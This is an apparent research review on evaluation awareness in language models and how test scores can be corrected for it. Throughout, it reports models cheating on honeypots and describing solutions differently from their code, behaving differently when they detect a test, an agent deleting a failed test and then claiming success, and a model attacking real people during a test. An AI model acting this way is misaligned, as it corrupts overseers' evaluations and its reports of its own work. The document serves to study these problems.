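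Some of Fable 5.2's cheating was also hard to spot. In a few runs the model described its solution as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and peralice at first thought the automatic grader's accusations of cheating were mistakes. If the added line made the model better at hiding shortcuts as well as less likely to take them, some of the fall from 34% to 7% could be due to cheating that went undetected, but the post does not establish whether this happened.

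A notice about monitoring can also affect a model's style. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates between four copies of GPT-5.2 on whether AI is conscious, and varied the prompt's description of observers. The ratio of different words to total words rose between the first and last rounds by about 25% when the prompt mentioned monitoring by human researchers, 22% when it mentioned an automated auditor, and 18% when it mentioned an audience that was not monitoring the debate.

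This is weak evidence of anything that matters for safety. It concerns only one model and one topic. The ratio tends to fall in longer texts because common words recur, and the prompt with an audience produced longer messages, which might account for some of the difference. A wider vocabulary also does not show that the model would have acted differently.

### What the model takes the test to be about

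A model that is told it is being tested may still not know how to pass. For example, an agent repairing a program might come across a locked file. It may look for a way round the lock if it thinks the test is of persistence, but will probably stop and ask if it thinks the test is of respect for restrictions.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied with FORTRESS requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries.

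Differences like this can cancel out. Suppose a model complies with 52% of requests when it does not mention a test, 70% when it mentions a test of ability and 35% when it mentions a test of boundaries. If it mentions the two kinds of test equally often, it complies with 52.5% of requests when it mentions any test. A researcher who only compared responses that mention a test with those that don't would find a difference of half a percentage point and miss the 35-point gap between the two kinds of test.

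The remarks may not have caused the whole gap on FORTRESS, because a request that looks harmless could lead a model both to comply and to write about ability. Qwen3-32B also accounted for most of the effect Knecht and colleagues found on harmful requests, so it may be unusually sensitive. Even so, the result suggests that their average effects were so small partly because the sentences they inserted were the same for every benchmark and did not say what the test was for.

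The best evidence on this point comes from Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026). They studied agents on long tasks in which a warning, restriction or obstacle forces a decision that could affect safety. For six models, they compared success rates in OpenAI's safety evaluations with those on similar decisions in real use.

All six models did worse in the evaluations, and the gap was largest in those that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing. Hsu and Arnesen then told the agents that they were being evaluated, which made no significant difference by itself. Telling them the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and telling them an incorrect one lowered it.

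This fits Abdelnabi and Salem's finding that awareness of a test can push behaviour in either direction. It also shows that an evaluation can make a model look worse than it is in real use. But telling an agent that a test is about respecting restrictions comes close to instructing it to respect them, much as de Quidt and colleagues told people what the experimenter expected. The experiment therefore shows that agents respond to a stated objective, but not that their own unprompted guesses cause the gap. The evaluations might also have been harder than the decisions in real use, despite the researchers' efforts to match them.

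The line that peralice added is less neutral than a plain notice of evaluation because it includes the claim that the benchmark measures behaviour. A model could take this as a hint that how it reaches a result will count. That may be why the line had a large effect on Fable 5.2, while Hsu and Arnesen's plain notice had none on their agents. This explanation does not account for why the same line had so little effect on Fable 5.1.

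### Why the studies disagree

Differences in what each experiment changed explain most of the disagreement. Knecht and colleagues changed what a model wrote about testing but left the prompt, including any signs of a test, the same. Many models wrote similar remarks again after the researchers cut them out, sometimes for 20 attempts in a row. This suggests that a model could still recognise a test without writing the remark, so removing the remark might not remove the effect of recognition.

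Written reasoning can also misrepresent what influences an answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. In one run, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its estimate down to 36 million, while the summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest.

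Betley and colleagues detected the bet's influence by reversing the rule in other runs and comparing the estimates. No single answer proved that the bet mattered. Someone who only deleted sentences about the bet from the model's reasoning might easily have concluded that it had no effect. The same method could also miss the effect of a model's awareness that it is being tested.

A remark that the researcher inserts may be unconnected to the rest of the model's reasoning, so a small effect shows only that those words have little influence at that point. Remarks the model makes on its own avoid this problem, but they are more common on some prompts and runs than others, so other differences may come with them. Steering reaches recognition that neither method can, but it may also change other things.

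Differences in how researchers measure awareness add to the confusion. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* concluded that detecting evaluation-like contexts has a measurable effect on the safety of open models' behaviour. But the results from six methods of studying awareness were barely correlated, and they fell into three loosely related groups: detection in behaviour, internal activity, and sensitivity to safety-related wording. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about "awareness" because they measured different things, and both could be correct about what they measured.

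In its audits, Anthropic checks whether a model is aware of being tested by examining the model's internal activity and having a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the evidence links awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 32% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Claude Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2.

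These figures suggest that awareness is influencing more of the models' choices, but cheema points out that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how it changes them. A link between awareness and a choice does not show what the model would have chosen without that awareness. The influence may be harmless in some cases, such as when the model mentions its suspicion and then carries on as normal. Anthropic asks Claude in its published principles to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it, so training might make Claude better at recognising tests but reduce the effect on its behaviour.

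Training could also have the opposite effect. Knecht and colleagues warn that models now learn from public discussions of other models recognising and gaming tests, and might learn to connect the two. Their results come from open models available in early 2026, and the difference between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 shows how quickly such results could become outdated.

### An experiment that could decide

In a draft report, Jonnalagadda (2026) asks whether describing a task as a test changes a model's behaviour through the remarks the model then makes about testing. Answering this requires varying the prompt and the remarks separately in the same experiment.

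Researchers could start with a task that offers a tempting shortcut, which the model takes about half the time, so that the rate can move in either direction. They would then vary three things independently:

- whether the prompt contains signs of a test or ordinary details of the same length and style
- whether it suggests that the purpose is to check ability, to check conduct, or neither
- whether they leave the model's remarks about testing alone or regenerate its reasoning until there are none

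They would also need a version that asks for good conduct without mentioning a test, because a notice about testing may work simply as an instruction. The competing explanations predict different results:

| What causes the change in behaviour | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| The written remark | Signs of a test change the shortcut rate only if the remarks stay in |
| Unstated recognition | Signs of a test change the rate even without any remarks |
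| The model's idea of the purpose | Suggesting ability and suggesting conduct move the rate in opposite directions |
| Ordinary obedience to instructions | Asking for good conduct has as much effect as a notice about testing |

More than one of these could be true, and the sizes of the effects would then show how much each contributes. Repeating the experiment with successive versions of a model would show whether the answer is changing, and using questions instead of a shortcut would show how much the answer depends on the task.

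*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the surrounding scenario looked. Adding convincing names and dates to an implausible task might therefore not change whether a model recognises the test. Regenerating the model's reasoning until it contains no remarks about being tested may also select the runs in which the model was least suspicious. A record of recognition that does not depend on such remarks would help detect this selection. Donnelly and colleagues' § symbol provides one for each answer, but only in a model specially trained to use it.

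If the effects are small, the experiment would have to be large. At the usual 5% significance level, about 30 runs of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall like Fable 5.2's, from 34% to 7%. Detecting one like Fable 5.1's, from 57% to 53%, would take about 2,400 runs of each. Detecting a change from 50% to 55% between any two of the 12 combinations above would take roughly 1,600 runs of each, or about 19,000 for one model. Jonnalagadda's report covers 32,170 runs, so an experiment of this size is feasible for short answers, but it would be very expensive for agents that work on a task for hours.

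## What an AI evaluation can establish, and how its results can be corrected

Even if researchers knew exactly how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, evaluators would still have to say what property a test score measures. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that a developer who calls a model "safer than its predecessor" means it scored better on a set of tests somebody built. These tests are supposed to measure the model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, not what it is able to do. Evaluators can't check them the way a nurse checks a thermometer against melting ice, because there is no reference model whose propensity for harm is already known.

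### What a score stands for

Social scientists call a property of this kind a construct, meaning a theoretical quantity, such as anxiety or mathematical ability, that nobody can measure directly. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers should borrow social scientists' methods, and they describe four levels of measurement, from a broad concept to the measurements themselves. Their main example is the amount of demeaning text that a chatbot produces. The background concept is everything people might mean by demeaning text. Researchers narrow this to an explicit definition, such as how often the chatbot equates certain social groups with animals, objects or diseases. They then build an instrument, such as a team of annotators with written guidelines, which produces the measurements.

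Separating the levels shows which part of a test a criticism applies to. The objection that the definition leaves out common slurs, for example, is a criticism of the definition, and more careful annotators would not help. Wallach and colleagues add that an instrument with good evidence of validity in one context may not be valid in another. A safety test may therefore be valid under test conditions but not for deployment.

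*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers of the same article agreed only moderately. The paper gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that students sit without calculators. The setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers.

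Without an independent standard, researchers can still check whether tests agree where they should. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two such checks. Tests of the same ability should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The simplest model behind both is

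score on a test = λ × ability + error

where λ is how strongly the test depends on the ability. If all the quantities are on a standard scale and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their λs. Two mathematics tests with λs of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. If one of them also correlates at 0.70 with a test of poetry, it may be measuring general ability, or skill at answering test questions.

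The first check could be misleading if models recognise that they are being tested. Suppose some models recognise tests more readily than others, and behave well when they recognise one. Ten recognisable honesty tests would then rank the models in much the same order even if none of them measured honesty.

The scoring rule also affects the result. Suppose a model answers 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try. If a question counts only when the model gets five differently worded versions of it right, and its errors on them are independent, its score falls to 0.97⁵, or about 86%. Both scores are correct, but someone deciding whether to leave the model unattended needs the second one.

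### Working back from a mixed result

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 tests and the model misbehaves in 30 of them, or 3%. The model recognised 400 of the tests and misbehaved in only 2 of those, or 0.5%. The other 28 cases must come from the 600 tests it did not recognise, where the rate is therefore

(0.03 − 0.4 × 0.005) / 0.6 ≈ 0.047, or 4.7%

This is already more than 1.5 times the headline figure. Because of chance variation, 28 cases in 600 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3.2% to 6.7%.

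The calculation assumes that the evaluator knows which tests the model recognised. If the detector misses 30% of them, it flags 280 and leaves 120 mixed in with the unrecognised ones. At a misbehaviour rate of 0.5%, those 120 tests add 0.6 expected cases, and the estimate becomes

(28 + 0.6) / (600 + 120) ≈ 0.040, or 4.0%

An evaluator who knew the detector's miss rate could correct this error, much as the experimenter did with the cold thermometer. Dividing the 280 flagged tests by 0.7 recovers the 400 and brings the answer back to 4.7%. If the evaluator knew only that the detector misses between 10% and 50%, the answer would lie between 4.1% and 6.2%. Evaluators may not know even that much, since the tools Donnelly and colleagues tried did little better than chance on some sets of prompts.

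The correct figure of 4.7% covers only the tests the model did not recognise, and those may differ from the recognised tests in other ways too. The recognised tests might be the crude ones, with requests so plainly harmful that the model would have refused them even without recognising the tests. Or they might be the most tempting ones, and the model would have misbehaved in many of them if it had not suspected a test.

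The evaluator wants to know how the model would have behaved in all 1,000 tests if it had recognised none of them. Without an assumption about the 400 tests it did recognise, the answer could be anywhere from 28 cases (2.8%) to 428 (42.8%). That 40-point range equals the share of tests the model recognised. Most of the precision in the 4.7% figure comes from assuming that the recognised and unrecognised tests are alike.

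Deployment also differs from testing because opportunities to misbehave are much rarer in ordinary conversations than in tests. If one conversation in 2,000 offered an opportunity like those in the tests, a misbehavior rate of 4.7% per opportunity would mean about 2.3 cases in every 100,000 conversations. Estimating the rate in deployment therefore requires knowing how often such opportunities arise, which test scores don't measure.

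### A declined assessment and a missing effect size

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that Apollo Research declined to formally assess an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on the grounds that the model's remarks about being tested made the evaluations unreliable. This arithmetic helps to explain that decision. If a model recognises 95% of its tests, only 50 out of 1,000 tests are informative, and the range of possible answers is 95 percentage points wide.

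Good behaviour proves little when the model knows that someone is checking, so declining was a reasonable response to it. Discounting misbehaviour looks unwise. Li and colleagues note that a model might misbehave in a simulation because it recognises that nothing there has consequences, but during a test of hacking ability at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software or services they rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the task.

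Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An evaluator who discarded every test in which the model suspected a simulation would have lost the evidence most relevant to this incident.

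The argument over Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is about what a developer should report after looking inside the model. Anthropic's audits linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, the company barely estimates how those choices changed, and its confusing wording and incomplete disclosure make it unclear even how common the awareness is.

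The missing estimate matters more, because a frequency alone cannot correct a score. The error in the measured rate of misbehaviour is

share of transcripts affected × average change in the rate within them

The audits would understate misbehaviour by less than half a point if awareness lowered it by 1 point in the affected 43%, and by nearly 12 points if awareness lowered it by 27, as one added line did in peralice's experiment with Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards, which makes the experiment relevant here. But the experiment used a single honeypot, and the added line announced a benchmark, so its result may not apply to the audits.

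Comparisons between versions of a model also become less reliable when the newer version recognises more tests. Suppose two versions each misbehave in 5% of the tests they don't recognise and 0.5% of the tests they do. The older version recognises 20% of tests and the newer one 60%. Their overall rates of misbehaviour are then 4.1% and 2.3%, so the newer version looks much safer although it behaves no better in either kind of test.

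### Measuring change with a calibrated instrument

When recognition stays the same, comparing a model with an earlier version of itself is easier than measuring either version on its own. A thermometer that always reads 2 degrees too high still measures a rise in temperature correctly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applies this idea to a model's disposition, meaning its stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests. Retraining a model for a harmless purpose can shift these tendencies without anyone noticing.

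One part of the instrument consists of 30 questions about whether the model would take more resources or influence than its task needs. Each question has six wordings, and a second language model classifies the answers. Kaplan first checked that the instrument shows no difference when the model hasn't changed, by asking the same model all the questions twice. Across 40 versions of the models, the two readings differed by 0.6 percentage points on average. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40, about as many as expected by chance.

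Kaplan then caused drift on purpose by training models on 6,000 answers to medical questions, with the share of subtly harmful answers varied from none to all. This produced a series of models with known, differing amounts of bad training, which safety tests usually lack. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often Qwen3.5-9B gave the aligned answer, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice.

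| Harmful share of the training answers | Reasoning switched on | Reasoning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, a model whose training was three-quarters harmful looked the same as one trained on good advice. With reasoning off, it scored 30 points lower. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a model could pass its safety tests with reasoning on and behave much worse with it off. Kaplan recommends testing both ways and reporting the setting.

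A developer who reports "no change" on this test can also say how large a change it might have missed. The smallest drift the test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 for the 80% detection rate. For questions about self-interest, this was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for a Llama model. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

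None of this establishes what the questions measure. Kaplan decided which answers count as aligned, and a hedged answer counts as misaligned. The doses show that the instrument responds to bad training, but a 30-point drift cannot be converted into an amount of harm in deployment. If retraining changes how the model reacts to tests, the resulting error does not cancel out, and Kaplan's questions look like test questions. Answers to the most test-like questions drifted no less than answers to the others, which is mildly reassuring, though Kaplan says it does not rule the problem out.

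### Making tests harder to recognise

The most obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. This assumes that evaluators can remove the signs of a test without changing the temptation, which proved difficult when Anthropic added detail that apparently hid some of the opportunities to misbehave. Evaluators also cannot safely remove every sign, because a test of dangerous behaviour should leave the model unable to do real damage, whereas a useful deployment gives it some power over the world. A sufficiently capable model could look for that difference, however realistic the rest of the test was.

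The July incident complicates this because the danger was real and the model still often produced arguments that it wasn't. Realism depends on both the evidence and how the model interprets it. Even if evaluators made a scenario more convincing, the model might continue to produce arguments against it.

Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests that developers filter descriptions of particular tests, training environments and oversight methods out of the pretraining data of potentially dangerous models. A model that had never read how a honeypot works would find it harder to plan around one. Cam thinks this is technically feasible and would help somewhat, but says the case relies heavily on intuition. Cam's group, Geodesic, is running experiments.

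The proposal assumes that models recognise tests largely because they have read about them. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn describes researchers training a model not to scheme, after removing the training examples that showed awareness of a test. The model's awareness still increased during training. This suggests that a model can learn to recognise tests without being shown examples of doing so, though it does not refute Cam, because the researchers removed example answers rather than documents. An agent with web access could also look up the documents that the filter had removed.

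### Evidence from real use

The West Virginia researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring cars on ordinary roads, and developers can similarly test an unreleased model on past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply, and graders count how often it misbehaves. After release, the same graders examine real traffic to check the forecast.

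Because real people wrote the prompts, the conversations give little away. Williams and colleagues compared the ways in which GPT-5.2 showed awareness of tests:

| Sign of awareness | Real use | Simulated deployment | Ordinary evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model classifies the conversation as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Written reasoning shows awareness of an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests |
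| Written reasoning considers the oversight process | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, the method's forecasts were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, partly because many of the rates hardly changed.

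The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute this error more to differences between the simulation and the real system than to differences between old and new conversations. They estimate that their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect simulation.

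Replaying conversations is harder when the model acts as an agent, because its next step may depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. A judging model mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitator had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. When the imitator lacked these resources, the figure was 11.6%.

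The method assumes that future users will ask for roughly what past users did, and that graders can recognise misbehaviour, often by reading the model's reasoning. It also assumes that the misbehaviour is common enough to find. A fault that occurs in 3 of every 100,000 replies has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000. One that occurs once in 10 million conversations would most likely not appear in the 1.3 million that Williams and colleagues analysed.

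OpenAI acknowledges that independent evaluators generally cannot get this evidence, because users' conversations are private. They can use public collections such as WildChat instead, but forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data.

Another option is to study models already in use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success, each in about 2% of sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then announced that the tests were converted. Because these results come from real use, they don't have to be extrapolated from an artificial test. However, the sessions came from a public dataset and from the research organisation Transluce's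 own use, so the rates may differ elsewhere. This approach also detects problems only after a model is in use.

### Changing the model, or bounding its answers

Steering changes a model's internal activity, rather than the test, so that the model behaves as though it were in deployment. In 2025, Hua and colleagues tried this on a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. According to Kaplan's summary, the steered model behaved in a test as it did with real users. The researchers could tell that the method had worked because they had created the difference in behaviour themselves, just as Christie knew when his artificial stars would cross the line. Researchers can't check the method this way on an ordinary model, because they don't already know how it behaves in deployment.

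Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in the forum thread *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, describes steering an ordinary model by suppressing several directions associated with evaluation awareness. Suppressing one that distinguishes tests from conversations moderately increased misbehaviour and reduced remarks about being tested. The steered model misbehaved more than Claude Opus 4.5 normally did, but less than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Random directions had much smaller effects, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the increase.

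The other awareness directions also had much smaller effects, and it is unclear which result a developer should treat as the corrected one. Steering assumes that a direction represents recognition of the test and little else, and that it is applied at the right strength. Outside evaluators usually can't use steering because they lack access to the model's internal activity.

Bounding, which de Quidt and colleagues developed for experiments on people, gives a range instead of a corrected figure. Hsu and Arnesen found the pattern that bounding requires: naming the correct objective of a test raised agents' success, and naming an incorrect one lowered it. For example, if an agent respects restrictions in 90% of runs when told that this is the point of the test, and in 60% when told that the point is speed, its rate with no idea of the objective should lie between the two.

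Telling a model the objective may amount to giving it an instruction. This makes it hard to say what caused a change in its behavior, but it is less of a problem for bounds on that behavior, because an instruction that pushes harder in the same direction only widens the range. The bounds fail if the model's behavior shifts in the opposite direction from the one intended, or if the hints already in the test are stronger than the evaluator's. They also cover only the model's guess about the objective. They do not show what it would do if it thought the consequences were real, and telling it "this is not a test" might make it more suspicious.

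A developer could instead train the model to behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test. If that worked, the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 would no longer cast doubt on the audits. But every example available before release, including those made to look like deployment, is part of training or testing. Kaplan describes a warning from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose model had learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned more widely. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

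Evaluators therefore have to check consistency against real use. Hsu and Arnesen define the "eval-production behavior gap" as the difference between a model's performance in an evaluation and its performance on comparable decisions in deployment, and OpenAI has begun to track it. Successful training should bring the gap close to zero. A small gap would be good evidence of consistency for the kinds of decision that people can match between the two settings, but weaker evidence for decisions that have not yet come up in deployment.

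### Whether better engineering is enough

Williams and colleagues' results are good evidence that the remaining problems are practical. The researchers didn't need a theory of why GPT-5.4 misbehaves to forecast its behaviour. They gave it the sort of messages it would receive, counted what it did and later checked the forecast. They have since fixed the mismatch that they suspect caused most of the simulation error. This resembles the approach Bogen and Woodward describe, in which investigators trace each source of error and deal with it separately. If the remaining problems are practical, evaluators need better simulators, larger samples, more reliable graders and more access to real conversations.

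The case for a theory of the tested system rests on situations that existing data don't cover. Replaying conversations works because the sample resembles the situations of interest. A more capable model with new tools will face situations that no past conversation contains, and Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence of robustness to such a change. To predict behaviour in those situations, an evaluator needs some reason to think that what the model does in one setting carries over to another. Stein's demand that the theory describe the instrument and the target together therefore applies to language models as well.

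Kaplan's experiment supports both sides. Careful engineering uncovered and measured the hidden drift, but evaluators could not tell from the instrument itself that reasoning was the setting to change. The explanation is also still incomplete. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler still appeared to hide about half as much of the drift as the model's own reasoning did. Understanding why might help evaluators identify which other settings conceal a change, but at present they have to try them one at a time.

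Engineering will probably be enough for common misbehaviour in familiar kinds of use. A forecast that is usually within a factor of two or three can guide decisions without an explanation of the behaviour, provided the developer checks it soon after release. Rare and severe misbehaviour probably requires a theory of how the model responds to being tested, because checking the forecast would mean waiting for the harm. The theory could be as simple as an astronomer's moving line of sight. To correct a score, it would have to specify which signs of a test the model responds to, how it interprets them and how much each one changes its behaviour.
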